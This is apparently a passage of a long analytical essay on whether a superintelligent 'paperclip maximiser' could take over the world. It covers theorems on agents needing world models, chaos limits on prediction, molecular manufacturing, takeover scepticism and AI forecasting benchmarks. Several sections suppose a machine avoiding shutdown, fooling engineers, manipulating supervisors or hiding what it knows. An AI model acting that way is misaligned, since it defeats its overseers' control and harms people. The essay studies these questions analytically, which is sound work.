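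An imperfect agent may change buttons in slightly the wrong place. With d = 0.1, the robot can choose the less likely option only if it is at least 90% as likely as the other. In none of these choices are the two options that close, so the robot must still change at three. With d = 0.5, it could change at two, three or four.

The examiner can fill in the whole table by repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome. Richens and colleagues compare this with planning, which derives the actions from a model and a goal, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal from a model and the actions. Their method infers the model from the goals and the actions.

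### How accurate the model must be

The theorem limits the difference between the true P and the value that the examiner works out:

error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) )

A goal involving ten runs of the bending machine already has a depth of 21, with one sub-goal for the button and two for each run.

| True probability P | Depth n | Shortfall d | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.1 | 0.106 |
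| 0.5 | 1,001 | 0.1 | 0.024 |
| 0.5 | 442 | 0.9 | 0.106 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 0.1 | 0.021 |
| 0.01 | 1,001 | 0.1 | 0.005 |

Longer plans and better performance both require a more accurate model. Even an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate (d = 0.9) must have a fairly accurate model if it maintains that rate over long enough plans. This agent, shown in the third row, needs goals about nine times as deep as those of the agent in the first row for the same guarantee of accuracy.

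For rare events the guarantee is much weaker. When P is 0.01 and n is 50, the possible error is twice P. Fifty sub-goals allow 24 runs of the bending machine, and no jams in 24 runs is the most likely result whether jams happen once in a hundred runs or never, so a robot that thought jams were impossible would press the same buttons as one that knew the true figure. The examiner would have to ask about at least 69 runs before even a perfect agent's choices revealed the difference. A paperclip maximiser could therefore be very good at plans of moderate length and still not know about the rare event that would ruin its takeover, such as an engineer opening a log file that nobody normally reads.

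An agent that optimises only for the next step needs no such model. Suppose the factory's machine needs wire tomorrow and can order from one of two suppliers. It has to know which supplier is more likely to deliver, but not whether that supplier delivers nine times in ten or two times in ten. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues proved that even when an agent's choices are perfect for immediate results, an observer can't use them to narrow down any single probability. A system might therefore set tomorrow's wire price very well without showing how well it understood the market.

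### A test with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tried the method in a small artificial world with 20 states and five actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering. They then gave the agents a simplified set of either-or goals and compared the recovered probabilities with the real ones. For goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced.

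Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee about any of them. The method still worked, which suggests that it only requires an agent to be competent on average. But the researchers had built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that an examiner can recover a model from behaviour alone when the agent has one. It doesn't test whether an agent built without a model would develop one, a claim that only the proof supports.

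### Guesswork, hidden states and uneven ability

Real AI systems often choose partly at random and rarely have access to all the relevant information. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to such systems, though the extension has a drawback.

For agents that can choose at random, d has to be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin to decide between the red and green buttons would always have at least half the best possible chance of success without knowing anything about jams. When d is below one half, the agent has to favour the likelier button whenever the difference is large enough, and the examiner can look for the point where its preference changes. The estimate is less exact than for an agent that never chooses at random. With P = 0.5, d = 0.1 and 24 runs, the error could be as large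 as 0.19, compared with about 0.11.

Cifuentes extends the theorem to hidden states and shows that it holds even in a world where every state looks the same to the agent. This is because the goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without realising it. Moving about at random will eventually bring it back to the bending machine, and no goal has a deadline. The agent needs to know only which result is likelier, and it settles that when it presses the first button. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if slow success counted for less, and that it does fail if the goals refer only to what the agent can observe. The extension is therefore a weak guide to a machine that has poor sensors and must meet deadlines.

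Cifuentes also reduced the number of goals an agent must be good at. The original proof uses options that combine a huge number of possible sequences, such as every order in which three jams could occur in ten runs. Cifuentes shows that choices between just two sequences are enough, for example one jam in a single run or five clean runs in a row.

The assumption that an agent is competent at every goal is harder to defend. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that if an agent is imperfect and decides only by its current state, its shortfall will exceed any fixed d below 1 once the goals are deep enough. They therefore examine one transition at a time, meaning a single combination of state, action and outcome. If the agent does well on goals that depend only on that transition, its model of the transition must be accurate, even if the rest of its model is not. In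 a test with goals of depth 100, this approach cut the error bound from about 5 percentage points to less than 1.

They also built a maze with 625 states and placed a key and a door where the agent had passed the examination, and a pen and some paper where it had failed. The agent fetched the key and unlocked the door by a nearly optimal route, but it often went round in circles when its task was to write on the paper. A paperclip maximiser's knowledge could be just as uneven. It would need to be accurate about the steps its plan depended on, but could be quite wrong about the rest.

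### The good regulator theorem

People often cite a much older theorem for the claim that capable agents need models. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, studied regulators, which keep results as steady as possible by responding to disturbances. Their examples include an airport control tower and a hunter who adjusts his aim to the flight of a pheasant. *From Maps to Metabolism* restated the theorem as recently as November 2026 in its strong form, that every good regulator must contain a model of what it regulates.

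Conant and Ashby proved only that, among the regulators that keep outcomes as steady as possible, the simplest always give the same response to the same state of the system. They call such a fixed rule a model. They also say that other regulators can be just as successful without being models, though these are more complicated than necessary.

A fixed rule may contain no information about the world. Suppose a furnace stays at the right temperature in all weathers if its fan runs at full power. The simplest perfect regulator is then a switch that is always on. It has one response for each kind of weather, so it counts as a model in the theorem's sense, but the response is always the same, so nobody could use it to work out the weather. Richens and colleagues object to the theorem for this reason, and John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the title and summary of the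 1970 paper perhaps the most misleading he has seen in mathematics.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a replacement that covers many more systems. Whenever a system succeeds at regulation, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them based on what it senses. But the beliefs may be trivial, and they belong to the observer's interpretation as much as to the system. The 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues is more informative than either result because the probabilities the examiner recovers must match the real ones.

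### Knowing causes

A takeover would change the world in which the machine had learned. Suppliers, officials and rivals would behave differently once it began to buy up steelworks. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, examined what an agent must know to keep making good decisions after changes of this general kind.

Suppose a machine accepts or rejects reels of wire, and rusty wire often snaps. The rust may weaken the wire, or damp storage may cause both the rust and the weakness. As long as conditions stay the same, the machine can reject rusty reels whichever explanation is true. But if somebody coats the wire to prevent rust and leaves the store damp, the right decision depends on the cause, because the coated wire will be sound if rust caused the weakness and as weak as before if damp did.

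Richens and Everitt proved that, in almost all tasks of a certain type, an agent that makes nearly the best possible decisions across a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate model of what causes what. The model approaches the true one as the agent's decisions approach the best possible. The proof covers only decisions that don't affect the thing being decided about, such as rejecting a reel of wire, which doesn't alter the wire. A later paper, cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), extends the result to decisions that do.

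Together, the two theorems imply that an agent needs more knowledge to cope with a changed world than to pursue new goals in a familiar one. The machine might learn from a table of probabilities that damp, rust and weakness tend to appear together, but not which causes the others. A machine that had only watched people cooperate with a paperclip company might be badly wrong about what they would do once the company threatened them.

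### One final goal and many sub-goals

The 2025 theorem assumes an agent that will pursue many different goals, including pointless ones like making a machine jam more than three times in ten runs. A paperclip maximiser has one final goal and wouldn't want jams for their own sake. If it only ever bent wire in the same factory, good habits might be enough, and the theorem wouldn't imply that it had a model of its world.

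A takeover involves far more varied decisions. The machine would have to decide whether to repair or replace a furnace, buy or rent a site, and persuade or avoid an official. To choose well, it would have to compare chains of uncertain steps, as the maintenance robot does. The proof by Richens and colleagues uses only n either-or goals of a particular kind for each transition, so an agent doesn't have to be good at everything for its choices to reveal a model. A successful paperclip maximiser would therefore probably need a fairly accurate model of everything its plans depended on, although nobody has proved this for an agent with a single final goal.

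The same model would also be useful for other goals. Richens and colleagues suggest this could explain why AI systems sometimes acquire abilities nobody trained them to have. For example, a system that learned to run a steelworks for its owners might already know much of what it would need to run one for its own goals.

Some of the theorem's assumptions don't fit the paperclip scenario well. The theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, but a machine that people have dismantled can't go back to work, and human extinction can't be reversed. It also assumes that the probabilities stay the same, while human opponents learn from what the machine has done. The theorem is therefore more convincing for furnaces and supply chains, where a planner has many chances to recover, than for a struggle over control.

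### Better than humans, or only good enough

The theorem compares the agent with the best possible agent, not with humans. In noughts and crosses, which a careful child can play perfectly, a perfect machine would know no more than the child. In a field where even the best humans are far from optimal, a machine could beat all of them and still fall far short of the best possible agent. Then d would be large, and the theorem would guarantee little about the machine's model.

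An accurate model also doesn't raise the limit on how predictable events are. A machine could know every probability in the table and still predict the next event no better than a well-informed person.

The theorem doesn't take speed into account, because it only requires an agent to reach its goals "eventually". A hundred thousand fast copies of a competent engineer could reach every goal years before a human team while using the same table of probabilities. The mathematics is therefore good reason to think that a paperclip maximiser must understand a great deal, but not that it must understand more than people do.

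### Reading the model out of the machine

The proof also suggests a way to assess a machine's understanding. An examiner could give the same either-or goals to a machine and to human experts, work out the probabilities implied by their choices, and see whose were more accurate. Richens and colleagues hope that people could extract a model from a capable system and use it to check whether the system's plans are safe. The extracted model would become more accurate as the system became more capable and the need for checking grew.

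The size of the real world makes this difficult. Even the 20-state world has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state to ask about. A factory with 100 machines, each either working or broken, has more than 10^30 states, even without counting the staff.

The examiner would also need an independent reason to trust the answers. Richens and colleagues can recover probabilities that nobody knew beforehand, but only by assuming that the agent is competent. Lu and colleagues' method checks the agent's competence, but the examiner must already know the true probability or have a good estimate of it. They also proved that if an agent performs badly enough, an examiner can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour looks competent. These limits are a serious problem for assessing superhuman understanding, because no human would know the answers to the most important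 questions. A machine might also know more than its choices reveal, because it plans badly or prefers to hide what it knows.

Richens and colleagues also see their theorem as implying a limit on capable AI. If long-term competence requires an accurate model, then training a generally capable agent is at least as hard as learning how the world works, which is difficult because data is scarce and the world is complex and unpredictable. Where an agent can't learn a good enough model in advance, it has to learn by acting, and it can learn only as fast as the world responds. That would slow down even MIRI's nation of fast-thinking scientists. People face the same limit, so it would hold back the machine most in fields where people already know nearly everything that anyone could learn.

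## Theoretical limits on predicting matter and people

A machine could know exactly which laws govern a system and still be unable to predict what the system will do, usually because the system is chaotic. In a chaotic system, a small uncertainty about the present grows exponentially, so even a forecast based on excellent measurements eventually becomes worthless. Some predictions about such a system can therefore never be very accurate, however intelligent the predictor is.

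### Twelve bounces

The researcher Jeffrey Heninger works through a simple example for AI Impacts. Three disks form a triangle at the top of a pinball table, and the player wants the ball to bounce between them for as long as possible. The table is flat and frictionless, so school geometry is enough to calculate the ball's path. Each disk has radius R = 2 cm, and the gap between any two is L = 5 cm.

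Imagine two balls on parallel paths, a tiny distance apart. They hit a disk at slightly different points, and because its edge is curved, they bounce off in slightly different directions. By the time they reach the next disk, the distance between them has grown by a factor of at least 2L/R, which is 5. The next bounce multiplies it by 5 again, and so on:

uncertainty after N bounces ≈ 5^N × initial uncertainty

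If the player can place the ball to within 10^-10 m, about the width of an atom, the uncertainty after 12 bounces is 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so of two balls that started an atom's width apart, one could hit a disk in the middle while the other missed it.

Measuring 1,000 times more precisely extends the prediction by only about four bounces, because four bounces multiply the error by 625.

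| Initial uncertainty | For comparison | Bounces until it exceeds a disk's radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-4 m | Width of a human hair | 4 |
| 10^-7 m | A virus | 8 |
| 10^-10 m | An atom | 12 |
| 10^-17 m | Far smaller than a proton | 22 |

Heninger treats the width of an atom as the finest precision that quantum mechanics allows, but the limit for the centre of a heavy ball is much finer. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, a more exact position means a less exact velocity, but this trade-off matters less for heavier objects. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the limit is around 10^-17 m, as in the last row of the table. The jiggling of atoms in the ball and the disks would spoil the shot long before that. Heninger's main point still holds, because even a player who somehow reached the quantum limit, with ten million times the precision, would gain only ten bounces.

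### Weather and brains

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* puts the limit on predicting the weather at about ten days. Beyond that, detailed simulations do worse than a guess based on local climate records. Forecasts within the ten days can still improve, as hurricane forecasts recently have with AI models, but each extra day is harder to gain than the last.

Chaos makes individual outcomes unpredictable, but their statistics often remain predictable. Nobody can predict whether it will rain on the paperclip factory on a given day next spring, but a machine could estimate how often it rains there in spring and choose the roof accordingly. In some chaotic systems even the statistics change unpredictably, which leaves a planner with much less information to use.

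AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies the same reasoning to people. Single neurons and small networks of neurons behave chaotically in some conditions, and the uncertainty about them typically multiplies in less than a second. Where a brain is chaotic, even the most exact copy would stop matching the original after about a second. The machine therefore couldn't manipulate a supervisor by trying a thousand arguments on a simulation of them and using the one that worked. This would also rule out plans in which a casual remark to one person sets off a long chain of events that ends with somebody building the machine a factory.

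It is unclear how much of human behaviour depends on this kind of brain activity. Recordings from the whole brain look unpredictable, but researchers can rarely tell whether the cause is chaos or ordinary noise. A supervisor who has gone home at six every day for years will probably do so tomorrow, whatever individual neurons do. AI Impacts accepts that people are partly predictable and suggests that the best predictions may come from rules of thumb, like those people use when they put themselves in somebody else's position. On this view, the limit on how well people can be manipulated may be fairly low. One way to check would be to study how well the most skilled human brainwashers do, which AI Impacts had not done.

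Unpredictable individuals are also less of an obstacle to a machine that deals with many people at once. Suppose the factory's machine sends an unusual request to 10,000 suppliers, each of which independently has a 2% chance of agreeing. It can't predict which ones will agree, but it can predict with near certainty that between 160 and 240 will.

### Planning around chaos

Critics reply that the argument from chaos would also rule out things people have already done, such as sending people to the Moon and learning to survive in Antarctica. The engineers and expeditions succeeded by choosing plans that didn't depend on unpredictable events, and a superintelligence could do the same. Heninger observes that professional pinball players already work this way. They catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to them, and keep it away from the parts of the table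 where its path is chaotic.

A planner can also correct course as events unfold. Heninger's calculation assumes that nobody touches the ball after the launch. If the player could see the ball and correct its path to within a millimetre after every bounce, the error would grow to about 5 mm by the next disk, and the player would then reduce it to 1 mm again. The ball could go on bouncing for as long as the player kept correcting it. Sensitivity to small disturbances helps the player, because a light touch has a large effect. Control can sometimes remove the chaos altogether. For example, a double pendulum, a standard classroom demonstration of chaos, will stand predictably upright if vibrated fast enough.

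This kind of control needs steady information and a way to intervene. If a paperclip maximiser lost contact with a site for a fortnight, it would lose control of whatever was chaotic there. Its opponents could also adjust their actions, and they could deliberately make themselves harder to predict, for example by having a guard roll dice to decide when to patrol, so that even a perfect forecaster could know only the odds.

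The replies show that some predictions can be limited while others could still improve greatly. AI Impacts contrasts pinball, in which nobody can plan far ahead, with chess, in which computers beat the best humans. How close people are to the limit in the fields that matter for a takeover depends on how many of those fields are like chess. Critics see no reason to assume that humanity has already found nearly all the regularities in the world. One critic imagines ten trillion AI copies of unusually clever and conscientious people, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a human and all working together with robot bodies. In this critic's view, they would be no better at predicting a pinball's thirteenth bounce, but they could easily outdo humanity at almost everything else.

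### How much a machine could learn from a little data

To plan around unpredictable events, a machine has to know which events are predictable, which it would normally learn from observation. Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) argues that a sufficiently good thinker would need very few observations.

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to flicker in a code, one bit per second, and after seven weeks people have received about four million bits, which form a picture. The next picture arrives ten years later. From the first few, physicists work out most of the laws of the senders' universe, which has five dimensions, and conclude that their own world is a simulation running inside it. The senders are slow and not very bright. Over the following ages, people learn the senders' psychology, persuade them to grant internet access, solve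 their equivalent of protein folding, and get an unsuspecting helper to mix chemicals that assemble themselves into tiny machines. The last part takes three days for the senders and half a billion years for the people in the simulation.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its favourite theory. Information theory limits how much a reasoner can learn from data, since each bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. This limit is generous, because twenty perfectly informative bits could pick one theory out of a million, and an ordinary video frame consists of millions of bits.

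A computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied in 2023 that hardly any of those bits would be about gravity. The first few frames would teach the machine a lot, such as that objects exist, are three-dimensional and can accelerate. Returns then diminish quickly, because the twenty-first frame of a falling apple contains almost nothing that wasn't in the first twenty.

Newton's theory differs from simpler ones in saying that all masses attract each other, and a webcam can't detect this attraction between apples. If two 100-gram apples hang half a metre apart in empty space, each moves only about a billionth of a metre towards the other in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about a tenth of that because of an arithmetic error.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with several billion times as much force. Two apples dropped side by side fall in parallel, which if anything suggests that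 they don't attract each other. The machine could explain their fall more simply by supposing that the ground pulls on everything equally, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. To prefer Newton's explanation, it would have to assume there is an invisible object about 10^25 times as massive as anything in the picture.

People settled such questions with specially built equipment. In the eighteenth century Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between metal balls with a delicate torsion balance shielded from draughts. The evidence for general relativity over Newton's theory came from small discrepancies in the orbit of Mercury and from photographs of starlight bending around the Sun during an eclipse. At the end of the article, titotal reveals that its two pictures, of an apple and of some grass, are computer graphics made without either theory of gravity, so a machine that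 had confidently deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world they showed.

Yudkowsky and titotal are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky says that the ideal reasoner would think of general relativity, while titotal denies that it would have good reason to believe the theory. Yudkowsky also grants in his story that a bit is useless if it is uncorrelated with what one wants to know. On the narrower question of what three frames of video could justify believing, titotal's argument is stronger.

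That matters less for the paperclip scenario, because titotal agrees that a real AI system would have far more data. It could read about Cavendish's balls and Mercury's orbit in a library. Even the people in Yudkowsky's story learn a great deal from the senders' physics papers. The practical question is how much undiscovered knowledge could be worked out from published results, and how much would need new instruments. The story is also a weak guide to how fast a machine could act, because its thinkers fit half a billion years into three days. That is about 60 billion times normal speed, or six million times faster than MIRI's imaginary nation of scientists.

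### Designing molecular machines

Bostrom expects a superintelligence to develop molecular manufacturing quickly, and most of the powers he describes it having depend on that technology. His source for it is a 1986 book by the engineer K. Eric Drexler. The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley thought Drexler's machines were impossible, and the two argued about it in letters published as Baum's *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003).

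Smalley objected that a machine can't pick up and place single atoms, because its fingers would be too fat to fit and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. His machines would use what he called mechanosynthesis, pushing reactive molecules together in exactly the right position, and the atoms would stay in place because they were already bonded to their neighbours. He expected such machines to carry out around a million steps a second, as reliably as a computer switches its circuits, and to fill desktop factories that could build more factories.

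Smalley replied that this was still too crude. Two molecules can react in many ways, and a robot arm that simply pushes them together will usually produce the wrong reaction. Living cells get the right reaction by using enzymes, large molecules that hold and guide the others. But enzymes need water, and nobody can make steel or silicon crystals that way. Drexler thought that if one set of conditions gave the wrong product, an engineer could change the conditions or choose a different product. Smalley expected the combinations that worked to make up "a very, very short list".

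Recent experiments allow a partial answer. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) describes a method in which tall molecules stand on a flat surface while a silicon chip hangs above them. Each molecule is both a probe for imaging the chip and a tool for adding atoms to it or removing them. The researchers lower the chip until a bond forms, then pull it away.

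Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, used the method to place pairs of carbon atoms on bare silicon. In one set of 197 attempts, the tool left its carbon behind only 54% of the time, and it often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The result was hard to predict because the calculated strengths of two bonds that compete during the transfer differ by less than 1%. The team could seldom complete more than about five steps of a planned structure in a row. They then redesigned the tool for removing silicon, replacing a germanium atom with a carbon atom because calculations indicated a stronger bond. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 trials.

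In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) kept the original tool but changed the surface. They covered the silicon with hydrogen and exposed only the spot where they wanted the carbon to go. The success rate for a single pair rose to 93%. They drew an X with 18 carbon atoms and built four-atom surface chains that nobody had reported before.

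Smalley was therefore right that pushing molecules together often produces the wrong reaction, and Drexler was right that changing the conditions can fix this without water or enzymes. But these experiments took place in a vacuum, mostly at 4 degrees above absolute zero, and are very far from factory production. With a 93% success rate per step, a series of 100 steps would finish without errors less than once in a thousand attempts. A one-gram steel paperclip also contains about 10^22 atoms, and a device that placed a million of them every second would take more than 300 million years to finish it. A useful factory would need an enormous number of such devices working in parallel, so it matters a great deal whether they could build copies of themselves.

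A superintelligence might work out more of the design in advance than chemists can, since chemical calculation could probably be improved a lot. The underlying physics is well known, and chemists rely on approximations because exact answers take too much computing. Blue and colleagues used a theory to find a better tool, and a superintelligence with better theories might have started with that tool. But even Drexler, the technology's chief advocate, expected development to go through several stages. Engineers would first use self-assembling molecules to make simple machines in liquid, then use those machines to gain some control over where reactions happen, and then use that control to build better machines. Even if a superintelligence planned all the stages in an afternoon, it would still have to build each set of tools before it could use them to make the next. It would need a laboratory,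 and every part of the design that didn't work as calculated would add time. Nobody has shown whether this would take decades or happen quickly, as Bostrom expects.

### Societies and the missing test world

The chemists could repeat the same step 197 times and count the results, but nobody can repeat an election or a war that way. This difficulty is central to Richard Hanania's argument against the takeover scenario in *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, though he calls himself a novice on the subject and says his confidence is low.

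Hanania thinks intelligence has sharply diminishing returns, because most problems are either too easy or too hard for more of it to help much. A fairly clever person will have more sensible ideas than a dull one about how the United States could bring democracy to China, but a genius may not do better than the fairly clever person. He suspects people overrate intelligence because they pay so much attention to the narrow range of things that only some people can do. The machine in Bostrom's story has to get from a computer in Silicon Valley to control over the Chinese leadership, which Hanania considers one of the problems that are too hard.

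Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence helps most with short-term goals, where detailed prediction is possible, and less with long-term ones. As evidence they cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts is not convinced, because leaders may need other qualities such as charisma, and a job that rewards charisma can also reward intelligence.

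Hanania's second point is that a machine could not practise taking over the world the way a program practises Go. A program that plays Go against itself is playing the real game, but the machine would have to practise in a simulated world. To find out whether the simulation was accurate, the machine would have to test it against reality, and Hanania argues that this would require the control it was trying to get.

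Hanania draws here on Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith's book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. As he understands it, they argue that complex systems are impossible to model in practice because complexity grows exponentially with the number of variables. He illustrates this with a party, where three guests form 3 pairs and six guests form 15. The number of possible groups grows exponentially, though the number of pairs does not. Six guests can form 57 groups of two or more, and sixty guests can form more than a billion billion.

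But most of those groups will never matter, and a host can run a good party without thinking about them. Politicians and generals also lack a test world, and some have still taken over countries. A machine could test its ideas about people without controlling the world. It could predict the news each day and check its accuracy, or try three versions of a letter on a hundred suppliers before writing to the rest. Thousands of copies could run such trials in thousands of towns and share the results.

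Hanania's argument is much stronger for decisive steps such as a coup, because even a small trial would be an attempted coup and would warn everyone. The machine would therefore have to get some of its most important predictions right the first time.

Hanania considers the objection that the machine could proceed step by step, without a master plan. It could learn to avoid being switched off, then gain influence over the company that made it, and then take whatever opportunities came up, outwitting people at each stage. He answers that every step would be harder than the one before. Being able to fool a few engineers doesn't guarantee being able to take over a state, let alone the world. Meanwhile, people would have time to adapt and to build other AI systems that could stop it. A clever enough machine would foresee all this, decide that world domination was too difficult, and settle for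 making the paperclip company more efficient, as its makers intended.

The point about time is good, although each success would also give the machine money, allies and experience for the next step. Hanania's conclusion about what the machine would then do is less convincing, because a machine trying to make as many paperclips as possible would accept a tiny chance of success. The Earth contains enough iron for about 2 × 10^27 one-gram paperclips. A one-in-a-million chance of making them all averages out to 2 × 10^21 paperclips, while a factory that made a billion a year would produce only 10^15 in a million years. Such a machine might wait for better odds, but it wouldn't settle for making paperclips efficiently just because a takeover would probably fail.

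### A prediction about forecasting and persuasion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) turns this scepticism into a testable claim. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human limitations matter less in most real-world tasks than they do in chess. Computers win at chess largely because they can do long calculations at high speed, which most work doesn't require. They also argue that many other areas have a high "irreducible error", meaning mistakes that nobody could avoid because the events are partly random. In those areas, the best people are already close to the limit of what is possible.

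Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when those people work in teams with simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Both abilities would be very useful to a machine facing human opposition. They also argue that the world limits how fast a machine could improve at such things. Self-driving cars, for example, took more than two decades to develop because mistakes on real roads are dangerous. New knowledge about people and societies may require experiments on them, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that societies will let AI developers scale those up quickly. A hostile machine wouldn't ask for permission, but large experiments on the public are hard to hide.

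The prediction uses a demanding human baseline, so a machine would not refute it by forecasting better than ordinary members of the public or a single expert working without tools. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that they haven't settled how much allowance to make for small human weaknesses. People often give inaccurate probabilities, for example by saying 95% about things that happen 80% of the time, and they lose patience in long conversations. If a machine won only because it avoided such faults, it would be debatable whether it had "meaningfully" outperformed people.

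If machines repeatedly beat the best human teams on the same questions, that would show that people had room to improve. A tie would fit the prediction, but it wouldn't show that both sides were as accurate as possible, because they might have learned from the same sources and be missing the same things.

Persuasion is harder to test fairly. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that in one set of experiments with language models, some participants only had to say whether they now believed a claim, and others were asked to donate a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. Neither task resembles helping a machine escape from its owners. Researchers can't ethically try to talk people into ruining themselves, so no experiment can include the most relevant cases.

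Even if the prediction about persuasion is correct, it limits only how well a machine does in each conversation. Suppose an ordinary human swindler could talk one person in 10,000 into helping the factory's machine. A swindler who approached ten people a day would need almost three years, on average, to find one. An equally skilled machine that could talk to ten million people would find about a thousand.

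## Controlled tests of physical understanding

To find out how much detailed weather forecasts could improve within their ten-day limit, somebody has to build a better forecaster and compare it with the old ones. Researchers have made such comparisons for several sorts of physical understanding, with very uneven results. A machine now predicts hurricane paths better than professional forecasters do, but several advanced models still miscount the coffee mugs in a picture.

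### Hurricanes

Google DeepMind's AI model WeatherNext learned to forecast from nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and the records of almost 5,000 storms. Older physics-based models need a supercomputer to solve the equations that govern the atmosphere. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), which accompanied a paper in Nature, reports a test on cyclones from 2023 and 2024. On average, the model's three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, a gain that normally takes about a decade.

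Live forecasts are a stricter test, because nobody can adjust a model to fit storms that haven't happened yet. In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compares forecasts for the Atlantic and Pacific up to 6 September 2026. The DeepMind model's five-day forecasts of a storm's path had errors up to 30% smaller than those of the US National Hurricane Center. The two predicted storm strength about equally well, and an automated aid that combines several models and corrects their usual errors predicted it better than either.

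The model kept its lead in predicting storm paths into October, when Hurricane Isaias hit Florida. Three days ahead, it predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours (Lowry, 2026, *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*). The main European and American physics-based systems predicted landfall too far west and at least a day late.

The Center's forecasters are a demanding human baseline because they are professionals who can consult all the leading models, including DeepMind's, along with live data from aircraft and satellites. But they deliberately give up some accuracy for consistency, because a model's forecast can swing back and forth every six hours and a mayor can't keep reversing an evacuation order. For Hurricane Lowell, which passed Hawaii in September, the DeepMind model had the smallest errors overall, but its forecasts jumped around a lot. James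 Franklin, the former Center official who compiled the figures, thought the official forecast had settled on the right path sooner.

A model can also be very good at one part of a problem and very bad at another. According to Lowry's September article, a European AI model predicted storm paths about as well as DeepMind's in 2025, but its forecasts of storm strength were worse than a guess from climate averages. Its developers have since added a correction that cut the error in storm strength to a third of what it was in tests on the 2025 storms.

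The AI models also rely partly on human physics. Dan Brown, the Center's operations chief, points out in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that they were trained on a baseline built with physics-based models. Nobody fully understands why WeatherNext works so well. It divides the world into squares 28 km across, a much coarser grid than specialists thought necessary for predicting a storm's strength.

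The hurricane results are good evidence that people had not reached the limit of how well hurricanes can be predicted and that a machine can surpass them at it, which supports the idea of superiority in some fields. But WeatherNext had decades of careful records to learn from, and it only has to predict storms, not steer them. A paperclip maximiser might find similar records for a modern steelworks, where sensors log temperatures, but it would find much less about how to free a jammed conveyor belt in an old mine.

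### Questions from textbooks and everyday life

Language models are now very good at written physics problems. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts checked six leading physics tests and found faults in all of them, including wrong reference answers, ambiguous questions and marking mistakes. On the corrected tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than 90% of the problems at least once in four attempts. The published scores had considerably understated the models' ability, and in many cases a correct answer had been marked wrong because the answer key was mistaken. Examiners can still find such errors when they know the subject better than the model does, or can at least follow its reasoning. If a model understood a field far better than they did, they might mark its correct answers wrong.

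*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers kept a question only if at least one recent model had got it wrong and at least three out of four people had got it right. They then wrote three variants of each, changing details such as the names or the layout but not the difficulty. This produced 136 families of four questions, more than half of them with pictures.

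Eighteen models answered every question six times, without tools. Kelly and colleagues used the results to calculate how often a model would be right on a single try, and how often it would be right on all 16 tries at a family of questions, with four tries per question.

| Model | Single try | 16 out of 16, all families | 16 out of 16, mathematics and symbols | 16 out of 16, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
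| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI, a smaller model) | 74.8% | 25.6% | 30.0% | 21.3% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on the stricter measure. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. Most often, a model misjudged a position, direction or path in a picture, or miscounted objects.

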